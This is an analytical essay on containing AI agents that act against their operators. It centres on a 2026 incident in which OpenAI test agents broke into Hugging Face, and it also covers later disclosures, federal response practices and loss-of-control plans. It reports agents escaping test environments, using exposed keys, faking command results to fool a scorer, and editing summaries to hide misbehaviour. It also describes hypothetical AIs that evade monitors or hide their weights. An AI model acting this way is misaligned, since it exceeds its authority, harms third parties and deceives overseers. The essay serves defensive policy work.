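AI models that nobody can withdraw after release are a problem for response when attackers use them, but in this incident one was the defenders' best tool. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and test it before an incident. It did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Its advice is good for a company with its own AI hardware and staff, but a hospital or a town government is unlikely to have either.

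Providers could help such organisations by approving responders in advance. OpenAI has a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models' hacking skills, but it added Hugging Face after the incident, too late to help in the first hours. Advance approval matters more as providers tighten their filters against attackers, as Anthropic did that summer with a stricter classifier on Fable 5. Each tightening may also block more defenders, who will discover this while they are responding to an attack.

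### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

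The outside investigators made no findings about how well OpenAI responded. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, explains in a summary that the agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the events after 13 July, when the agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. The public account of the response therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings. OpenAI's account is detailed and often unflattering, which makes it more credible, but nobody independent has published an assessment of it.

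Misbehaviour can spread quickly among agents, so a problem that is small when a responder catches the first one may be large by the next morning. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. More than 50 had found the board within a few hours of its first message, and within four hours they had a general method for cheating on the test.

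The agents also tried to tamper with the logs of their actions, which responders depend on. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. All of the fakes were small tests and easy to notice, and the investigators saw no successful change to the original records they relied on. The agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

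Hugging Face's response may not have been the only reason the attack ended. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's staff and AI tools with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems, but METR's timeline shows that the attack was already winding down after a large number of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why those runs ended.

### Thirty minutes to decide

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, accepts that the company should have responded sooner to some early signs. OpenAI is rewriting its response plan to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Monitoring systems now page researchers and security engineers automatically. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish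 within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On 27 June, staff judged a real alert unimportant and let the test continue. Under the new rule, a real alert in the top category leads to a pause even if it seems to have an innocent explanation. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, responders would have paused the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule might not have applied, because that alert concerned unusual requests to manage access rights and nobody knew at first that it was connected to Hugging Face.

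Severity ratings are therefore the weak point. If staff rate an alert as moderate because they expect hacking in a hacking test, the 30-minute limit doesn't apply. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut systems down without waiting for a person. That would remove the delay, but the shutdown would still depend on the rating.

The plan also relies heavily on reading the models' chain of thought, the working notes a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI had monitors for this before July but had not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of this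 kind of behaviour, so the current system would catch this incident more easily than a new one. And a page in July would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently from the staff on 27 June.

Future models may also be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had evaluated its next model, Astra, and found that the chain of thought can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. A monitor that would have caught the July agents may therefore miss later models.

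### Incidents that came out later

The Hugging Face break-in became public within days because the victim announced it. Other incidents took much longer to become public, and outsiders found several of them. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode.

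OpenAI said at the time that nobody had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the company had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. But it acknowledged that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

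On 16 September, OpenAI launched its new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that affect other organisations, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI classed the Hugging Face incident as complex, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

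So the cases that outsiders most need to hear about have no deadline, because a company may have to warn a victim and close a flaw before it publishes. People who disclose software flaws face the same problem but still work to a limit, such as CERT/CC's 45 days. The shorter targets wouldn't necessarily have helped in July either, because twelve business days from the alert of 27 June would have ended in the middle of July, after the break-in was over.

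OpenAI published six cases with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes them:

- An unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work, so as to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing.
- GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries during training to cover up mistakes or misbehaviour.
- A model looking for company earnings searched for other people's exposed access keys, used them, and invented the figures when it still couldn't find them.
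- A model that needed a source for an answer about lake sizes uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that.
- Agents used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents with orders to use only local files shared them through a public website.

None of these incidents was a disaster, and they are useful mainly as near misses. OpenAI warned that they don't show how common such behaviour is. Agents that used a software repository as a message board, or took exposed keys from the internet, were doing what the July agents did, but on a much smaller scale. OpenAI was slow to disclose the incidents, though. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the uploads to October 2025 and the local-files case to April 2026, so OpenAI published them about eleven and five months after they happened.

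On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites in unexpected ways, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. Transluce, a research lab that studies AI behaviour, had given OpenAI new details of this activity. It had also found a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education site.

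*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) explains how Transluce did this without access to OpenAI's records. The agents had sent requests through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, which kept copies. On 17 June they made more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's site, apparently to answer a public benchmark question about bullying in schools. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". The researchers did not confidently link a similar attempt on Canada's national archive to OpenAI.

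Transluce told the Education Department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. The department found no effect on its site. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that an OpenAI agent got past access limits on an Australian portal for Medicare statistics in June and that OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked and was prioritising the most severe.

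That's a sensible order for a company with a large backlog. But a provider that learns in September what its agents did in June is too late to contain the incident. It can only tell the victims and repair the test. Transluce succeeded because the agents happened to use a service that saves what passes through it. This kind of investigation would miss agents that left no public trace.

The Indian Express reports that, besides OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot disclosed similar incidents months after they happened, and Hindustan Times adds Google's agents to the list. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations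 of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and examine their training data. That would be a much wider remit than METR had at OpenAI.

### What one contained case is worth

Supporters of incident response can cite much of this case as evidence. Hugging Face caught a new kind of attacker with methods it already had, limited the damage and regained control within days. The two companies shared evidence, JFrog fixed its product, and other developers disclosed cases of their own. OpenAI made mistakes that organisations know how to correct. Nobody had passed on a warning, and nobody had a clear duty to stop the test. Because the model ran only on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could shut it down completely, though finding every version took a while.

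But the response deserves only part of the credit for the mild outcome. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and a Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud provider was set to simulate the action without carrying it out. No response team had brought about this caution. The agents had wide access to Hugging Face's systems for about two days, and an intruder who wanted to do damage could have done a lot in that time.

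The sample is also biased, because people only know about incidents that somebody detected, and those are the ones responders had a chance to contain. One success would be unsurprising even if teams failed half the time. The wiki posts and the government websites are better evidence about detection, because they were found by searches after the event. In those cases the agents finished what they were doing, which turned out to be harmless.

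In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This would be true if the next agents to escape do more harm or hide better, but we can't tell from the July incident whether they will. The warnings in that incident came early and repeatedly, in plain English, yet OpenAI failed to act on them for six weeks. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

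The case is fairly strong evidence that ordinary security practice can clean up after AI agents that aren't trying to cause damage, but weak evidence that a developer will notice in time that its own agents are the intruders. OpenAI's new rules are meant to address that failure to notice. Their first real test will be whether OpenAI's staff find the next incident before a victim or an outside researcher does.

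## Can response teams contain an AI system that acts against its operator?

OpenAI could stop the July 2026 attacks by shutting down a model that ran only on its own computers. Responders would have a harder job after a loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operator's limits and the operator cannot promptly stop it. The system might anticipate a shutdown or run on somebody else's machines.

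### Why an agent is harder to contain than a worm

A computer worm follows fixed code. Every copy of Conficker ran the same code, so defenders could work out in advance which addresses to block. The worm's author had to release a new version to get around the blocks.

An AI agent can change its plan. It chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, so nobody can work out its next move by inspecting the model file. After OpenAI closed the flaw its agents had used in early July, the agents found another within two days. The growth equation that described Slammer's spread also assumes that all copies behave alike, whereas agents can divide up the work or go quiet.

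In July, the responders' main problem was that they didn't know what OpenAI's agents were doing, rather than how fast the agents moved. So far, agents have been much slower than worms. OpenAI's agents took more than three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's data, while Slammer reached most of its victims within ten minutes. Agents will get faster, however, and speed is a common worry. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in NIST's May workshop expected some agent failures to unfold faster than people can react.

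Copying is slower for an agent too. The whole Slammer worm was 404 bytes long. Suppose a large model's weights take up one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, sending them takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{9}\ \text{bits per second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds},$$

or more than two hours. Somebody who is watching the network should notice a transfer that size, and the copy then needs expensive chips to run on. But an agent can multiply without moving its weights. With a stolen API key, it can start more agents on a provider's servers, where they may look like a customer's ordinary work.

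Responders also have to assume that the agent can read their messages. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and an agent with similar access to email could learn of a planned shutdown. Human intruders read responders' messages too, so experienced teams already know to switch to phones or a separate chat service.

Response teams have less experience with an agent that behaves differently when watched. Some malware does nothing harmful on an analyst's isolated machine, but the analyst can often find the code that checks for one. Nobody can find such a check by reading a model's parameters. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, warns that models may act differently in tests than in use. A responder who reruns a suspect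 model's task may therefore see good behaviour and wrongly clear the model.

Security teams usually contain an intruder by disconnecting the infected machine. This may not stop an agent that works through many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The team also has to find and revoke every credential the agent holds, some of which may belong to other companies.

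### What the US government means by a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that arise while companies train or test AI agents. The title uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), which a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov. The practices are therefore not limited to machines cleverer than people.

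The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, as long as the operator imposed them to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident, although one was imminent or the danger of one was reasonably foreseeable.

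An event can qualify even if nobody is hurt. An agent that escapes from a test and looks around another company's servers would count, although California officials did not think the Hugging Face break-in met their state's threshold. The National Law Review lists other examples from the document, including making financial transactions or moving physical machinery without permission.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions by an agent that was misled by prompt injection or whose model an attacker secretly trained to misbehave. The agencies wanted to separate problems that originate with the AI from those that originate with an attacker, because computer security already has procedures for attackers.

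Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills sends $50,000 to a stranger. The right repair depends on the cause. If an invoice contained hidden instructions to make the payment, responders should block the sender and check every other agent that read the invoice. If nobody gave such instructions, the cause may lie in the model or its training, and other copies could do the same thing without being instructed to.

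The distinction between attacks and control incidents is much less useful in the first hour, when nobody knows yet whether the agent read something malicious. Either way, the immediate steps are to stop the agent's payments, revoke its access and keep the records. A company with separate teams for attacks and control incidents should let whichever team hears first take those steps, and classify the incident later.

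### The ten practices

The practices build on NIST's general guide to incident response and fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and protect the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Shut down unwanted activity |
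| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information with the public |

To prepare, a company should give each agent only the access it needs and expect agents to find mistakes in the setup often. The agencies single out two things to watch for: copying a model's weights and running the model where no one monitors it. The company should also score the severity of incidents, hold drills and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. Senior leaders should let a training run or test start only if they find the risk acceptable. The Vanguard USA notes that the agencies want companies to test their controls with attacks by AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

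To detect violations, the company defines what each agent may do and monitors the model, the software around it, the computer and the network. It can also plant canaries, such as a fake password that no legitimate task would require, and raise an alarm when an agent uses one. Many monitors are AI models that read what an agent writes, so an agent could include text meant to mislead them. The agencies advise treating everything a monitor reads as a possible attack on it.

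When something goes wrong, responders should automatically shut down the affected agents and pause similar ones. They should also preserve the weights, the logs and any actions that the system blocked, since a blocked attempt may show what the agent was trying to do. People should verify the key facts, and any AI models that help should come from a different model family than the affected agents. The Hugging Face responders analysed the attack on their company using a model from a different developer than the attacking model's, though they could not have known this at the time.

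Recovery is the practice OpenAI most clearly missed in July, when it restarted its hacking tests a day after rebuilding the service its agents had broken into. The agencies want companies to rebuild from trusted copies, check that every alarm and shutdown mechanism works, and confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions. A replay is a good minimum, but it tests only the route the agent took last time. OpenAI's controls could have passed a replay of the first July escape just before the agents escaped by another route.

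The agencies also make a recommendation that has no equivalent for worms. They ask companies to plan for "training-safe recovery", which means designing repairs that neither strengthen an agent's cheating nor teach it to avoid monitors. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. If an agent cheats on a task during training and the company resumes from that point, further training may strengthen the cheating. If the company instead penalises the agent each time a monitor catches it, the agent may learn to avoid the monitor.

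In the reporting stage, companies should tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach another target. They should give the victims' responders timelines and transcripts, and send details of near misses to NIST and the NSA after meeting any legal reporting duties.

Victims have been getting this information too late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes several delays from 2026. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so a victim told on day 84 has less than a week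 to save the earliest records.

The article's main criticism is that the agencies wrote their document for laboratories, although about half the incidents disclosed since July reached someone outside them. The agencies tell laboratories to revoke the credentials they control, but the victim has to revoke the rest and search for anything the agent left behind. The criticism is fair, although the agencies never presented the document as a guide for victims. The document's larger weakness is that it mostly deals with agents that a company can still shut down.

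### Who acts in an emergency?

Planning for worse cases has only recently begun. Somani and colleagues define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In July 2025 they found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making reporting compulsory.

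*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a scale that grades incidents by how severe they are and how long they last, from "Deviation" through "Bounded" to "Strict" loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on warning shots describes five levels meant to show policymakers when to pause and intervene. Whittlestone and Hobbs (2026), at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, name three conditions that make loss of control possible: the system's aims differ from its operator's, it resists correction, and it has enough power for this to matter.

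*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for containment, but covers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is still possible, the response depends on whether the AI is deliberately working against people. Accidents, such as trading agents setting one another off, are handled with circuit breakers, which cut connections automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. If the AI is an adversary, people authorise increasingly strong measures and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

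| Class | Against an adversary | After an accident | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | The developer or the operator of a single facility |
| 1 | Shutting down computing clusters or parts of the network | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks | National authorities, with help from other countries |
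| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | The highest political leaders |

OpenAI handled the July incident with Class 0 measures. The incident also shows how hard it can be to choose a column. About 700 agents worked together, got around obstacles and tampered with records, as an adversary would. But they were trying to get answers to a test, and there is no sign that they had a larger plan to escape human control. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that telling the two kinds apart matters a great deal, but leaves the method to later work. Until a method exists, responders should probably treat an agent that adapts to their measures as an adversary, whatever its motives.

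The bigger the measure, the surer leaders will want to be. Gruetzemacher suggests that a containment measure should be used once the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure itself would do. Uncertainty raises that threshold. Let $q$ be the chance that the alarm is real, $s$ the chance that the measure works, $H$ the harm it would prevent and $C$ the damage it would do. Acting is worthwhile on average if

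$$q\,s\,H > C.$$

Suppose shutting down a cloud region would cost \$500 million ($C$), the alarm has a 10% chance of being real ($q$), and the shutdown would work half the time ($s$). The shutdown is then worthwhile only if the harm at stake exceeds \$10 billion. Waiting for better evidence raises $q$ if the danger is real, but $s$ falls as the system spreads. Backup power, food stocks and offline hospital equipment lower $C$, so leaders can justify acting sooner. If the shutdown cost only \$50 million, the threshold would fall to \$1 billion. Gruetzemacher likewise argues for preparing society to withstand the response as well as the AI.

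Leaders also need the legal power to act. In September 2025, CLTR warned that the British government lacked the powers it would need in a crisis (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). A year later, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). China's national emergency plan already lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

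*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that American governors could use broad emergency powers written for floods and fires to make sweeping changes to AI policy. It recommends objective triggers and limits on how long the powers last. An independent finding that a trigger has been met takes time that responders may not have. Officials could reduce this conflict between speed and limits on power by agreeing beforehand on a few measurable triggers, and on an emergency order that expires unless the legislature renews it.

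### When the system runs on other people's machines

If an AI system has spread beyond its operator's computers, the operator can still revoke its own keys, warn the owners of the other machines and share what it knows about the model. The operator can't turn those machines off, but cloud companies can. A large model has to run in a data centre or something similar, so there may be only a few companies to contact. Some of them may be abroad, in countries that refuse to help or see the danger differently.

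A model small enough to run on ordinary computers would be much harder to remove. The closest precedent is the Conficker worm, which was still on nearly a million machines after six years. Defenders kept most of those machines from receiving commands, but blocking commands would do less against agents that each carry their own model, because they wouldn't need them.

Gruetzemacher therefore separates containing a system from neutralising it. He imagines an AI that has hidden pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the pieces. The reassembled AI might run extremely slowly, and it would have needed access to a great many devices beforehand. But the example shows why a lack of suspicious activity on a network doesn't prove that the threat is gone.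 Responders could be sure only by replacing the equipment or leaving it disconnected, which few governments would do for long.

RAND's Michael Vermeer has considered more drastic options, which Gruetzemacher reviews. One is an AI built to hunt down the rogue system, and another is a swarm of simple programs that would compete with the rogue system for computing power. Both are hypothetical, and the first might need to be as unrestrained as its target. Vermeer also found that shutting down the whole internet would be particularly difficult. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* reports that in September 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, called the AI "kill switch" a metaphor rather than a proven engineering solution.

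Gruetzemacher offers no response plan for cases where regaining control is impossible. He recommends taking steps in advance to make regaining control difficult rather than impossible, for example by ensuring that people can physically cut the power to large energy systems and that no software can stop them from doing so. These measures are worth having, but most of the work has to happen before the incident, so even a framework devoted to response depends on prevention in the worst case.

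### The first failure might be the last

The central objection to relying on incident response follows from this:

1. Response improves mainly by learning from failures.
2. People can learn from a failure only if they survive it and remain able to change things.
3. A sufficiently capable AI system might cause a first failure that nobody can reverse.
4. Society therefore can't count on learning to respond to that kind of failure, and has to prevent it.

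The first two steps are mostly sound. Engineers can plan for some failures they have never seen. Nuclear plants, for example, had emergency shutdown systems before they had serious accidents. But the history of internet security gives little reason to expect a complicated response to work the first time. In 1988 the Berkeley programmers had good patches within two days but no reliable way to deliver them.

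The argument depends mainly on its third step. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that nobody knows how to control an AI that could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. It contrasts such an AI with a nuclear weapon, which can do none of these things and is only an instrument. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. But a realistic chance is enough for the argument, because the loss would be so large. NDTV's *Humans Could Lose Control Of 'Superintelligent AI' Within 5 Years* reports that the Turing Institute sees a realistic possibility of AI that outperforms people at almost all important mental tasks within five years.

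How much comfort learning can offer depends on how quickly it reduces the danger. Suppose the first serious incident has a chance $p$ of being irreversible, and the lessons from each incident multiply the chance for the next one by $r$. The total chance of an irreversible incident is then at most

$$p + pr + pr^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-r}.$$

If $p$ is 1% and $r$ is 0.9, the total risk never exceeds 10%, however many incidents there are. But if more capable models cancel out the lessons from earlier incidents, $r$ is 1, and the chance of getting through 100 incidents safely is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows $p$ or $r$. A long run of harmless incidents is weak evidence about a danger that grows with each new model.

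### Do smaller failures come first?

Supporters of incident response can reply that lesser incidents will come before a catastrophe, which has been true so far. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing, and the Mitiga co-founder counted over 80, but none in either count was a catastrophe.

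Incidents have to be found before anyone can learn from them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs that summer and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Anthropic learned of these cases only because it searched, and two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

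Response teams may also draw the wrong lesson from early incidents. In one test of an OpenAI model, the testers had mistakenly left the internet connected and given an imaginary target a name that matched a real site. The model treated the real site as part of the exercise and attacked it. Checking the test setup would fix that problem, but it would do little about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which got out of their test environment through an unknown software flaw, and even less about a system trying to avoid being caught.

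More capable models can behave better most of the time and still be more dangerous. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that a more capable model can do more harm when it fails. Incidents could therefore become rarer while the worst ones become more serious. A system able to plan ahead might also have good reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, which would leave response teams with no small incidents to learn from.

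The organisational lessons from early incidents carry over best. Whatever the next agent's goal, companies will need to know who can stop a test, where an agent's credentials are and whom to call at another company. These lessons can spread quickly. After the July break-in, Hugging Face briefed 650 heads of information security, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*. But knowing whom to call doesn't help if the system shows no warning signs before it acts.

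Drills can prepare people for incidents that haven't happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which was run four times, each with a simulated committee of top American national security officials. This kind of exercise can expose a missing legal power or two agencies that each expect the other to act, but it can't show how a real AI would resist, because the scenario's writers decide what the AI does. Letting an AI model play the adversary in an isolated network would be a better test, though the model might be weaker than the one responders eventually face, or might hold back.

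Near misses are real events, so they don't have this problem, but people learn from a near miss only if they recognise it as one. OpenAI had several in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and kept testing. The federal definition should make near misses easier to recognise, but companies can choose whether to report them.

The remaining reply, that response complements prevention, is right for most incidents, because a company that has tried hard to keep its agents inside a test still needs a way to stop one that gets out. A quick shutdown might keep an incident from becoming irreversible. But having a response team can also weaken prevention. If executives believe the team will catch whatever goes wrong, they may run a more dangerous model or spend less on testing it, and the team would then have to deal with worse incidents.

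The objection therefore leaves plenty of work for response teams, but it rules out releasing a potentially uncontrollable system and fixing the problems as they appear. Developers would need good evidence that they could keep control of such a system before switching it on. Under the federal practices, senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk at that point, but each company judges for itself what is satisfactory.

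## What institutions would an AI response system need?

When an AI agent escapes human control, the company that built it usually decides whether to stop it, whom to warn and how much to publish. A system that also protected everyone else would need people to do six jobs. In the United States, where most leading providers have their headquarters, several bodies already do parts of these jobs.

| Job | Who does it in 2026 | What is missing |
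|---|---|---|
| Answer reports at any hour | Each provider for its own models, CISA for cyberattacks, NIST and the NSA for voluntary reports about agents | One contact point that can route any AI incident |
| Analyse what happened | Providers, CAISI, Carnegie Mellon's AI response team, and groups such as METR when a provider invites them | A right to see the model and its logs |
| Carry warnings between rival providers | The Frontier Model Forum | A link to non-members and victims |
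| Order containment | The provider, or the Commerce Department through export controls | A law written for the purpose |
| Investigate independently | Nobody permanently | A standing body that can compel evidence |
| Run drills | Companies, think tanks and some governments, now and then | Regular exercises for the people who would respond |

Even a specialist security agency can be hard to reach. In the spring of 2026, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found keys to CISA's cloud systems in a public code repository. According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), nine emails about the leak went unanswered, and CISA learned of it from a reporter on 15 May. The agency admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined". It also had no playbook for this kind of leak, so its staff wrote one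 during the incident.

Someone reporting an AI incident would also have to work out which agency to tell. Under the federal practices of October 2026, a company sends legally required cyber incident reports to CISA and voluntary reports about uncontrolled agents to NIST and the NSA, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. A power company may not know for days whether an intruder in its network is a person or an agent.

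Other companies often hold the evidence that analysts need. Participants in NIST's May workshop pointed out that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the records of an incident and the means of repair. ExecutiveGov reports that the participants wanted customers' contracts to include audit rights and a duty to notify. A hospital could ask for such terms the next time it buys an AI system, without waiting for a new law. But the records may contain patients' or employees' private messages, and the participants had no easy solution to this privacy problem.

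Drills are rare and mostly consist of discussion. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a day in March 2025 when the Canadian government and CIGI, a think tank, took about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives through several scenarios. Such discussions help people get to know one another, which mattered a great deal in 1988, but they don't show how long a response would take. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes exercises that measure how quickly a team sorts a report, how long an intruder stays in the system and how many organisations adopt the fix.

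### Sharing between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum has been responsible for building trusted channels between AI developers since its founding. Its members share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as methods of stealing a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to hack or to help with biological weapons. It takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

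The forum warned governments against rules under which sharing information accidentally triggers a duty to report. This worry is reasonable, because if warning a competitor about a jailbreak starts a legal deadline, a company's lawyers may advise against the warning. The forum's objection to deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis is less convincing, since a first report can be short. A larger limitation is that the forum serves developers, and a hospital dealing with an unknown agent has no obvious way to ask all of them at once whose it is.

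The AI-ISAC proposed in the 2025 AI Action Plan might have connected the two sides. Cybersecurity Dive noted when the plan came out that this would be the first such centre not tied to a single sector. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies were still circulating a draft memo and had no timeline. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". The Frontier Model Forum was already doing much of what such a group would do. Since then, there has been no public sign that the centre has opened.

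IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centres that sectors already have for sharing threat information, instead of creating a new one for AI. IT-ISAC is one of those centres and would lose members or attention to an AI centre, but its approach would reach hospitals and power companies through people they know. It would work less well for warnings that begin with an AI developer, unless the developers joined too.

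In July 2026 the US government opened the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which collects reports of software flaws that people have found with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. Valid reports then go to VINCE, the coordinated disclosure platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The United States has no similar public clearinghouse for flaws in AI models or for agents that misbehave.

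Companies also want legal protection before they speak openly. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has set up a new forum, ANCHOR-CI, where infrastructure companies can discuss threats with officials. The council it replaced had shielded participants from some antitrust and regulatory risks. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new charter omits this protection. A centre for AI incidents would probably also struggle to get candid reports if it opened without that protection.

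### The power to withdraw a model

The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 is the best test so far of a government's power to take a leading model away from its users. The order came three days after Fable 5's release. So when a model runs on its provider's servers, a government can go from a worrying report to a shutdown within days.

The procedure was much weaker. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of lawmakers had to ask for the decision's legal basis, and that a legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, challenged the decision in a federal lawsuit. At the end of the month the Commerce Department rescinded the controls completely but said that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". That left Anthropic and its competitors with little idea of what would trigger another order. The White House had also asked OpenAI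 to limit the release of its newest model. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes the approach as seemingly haphazard and reports widespread calls from the AI industry for more consistent rules.

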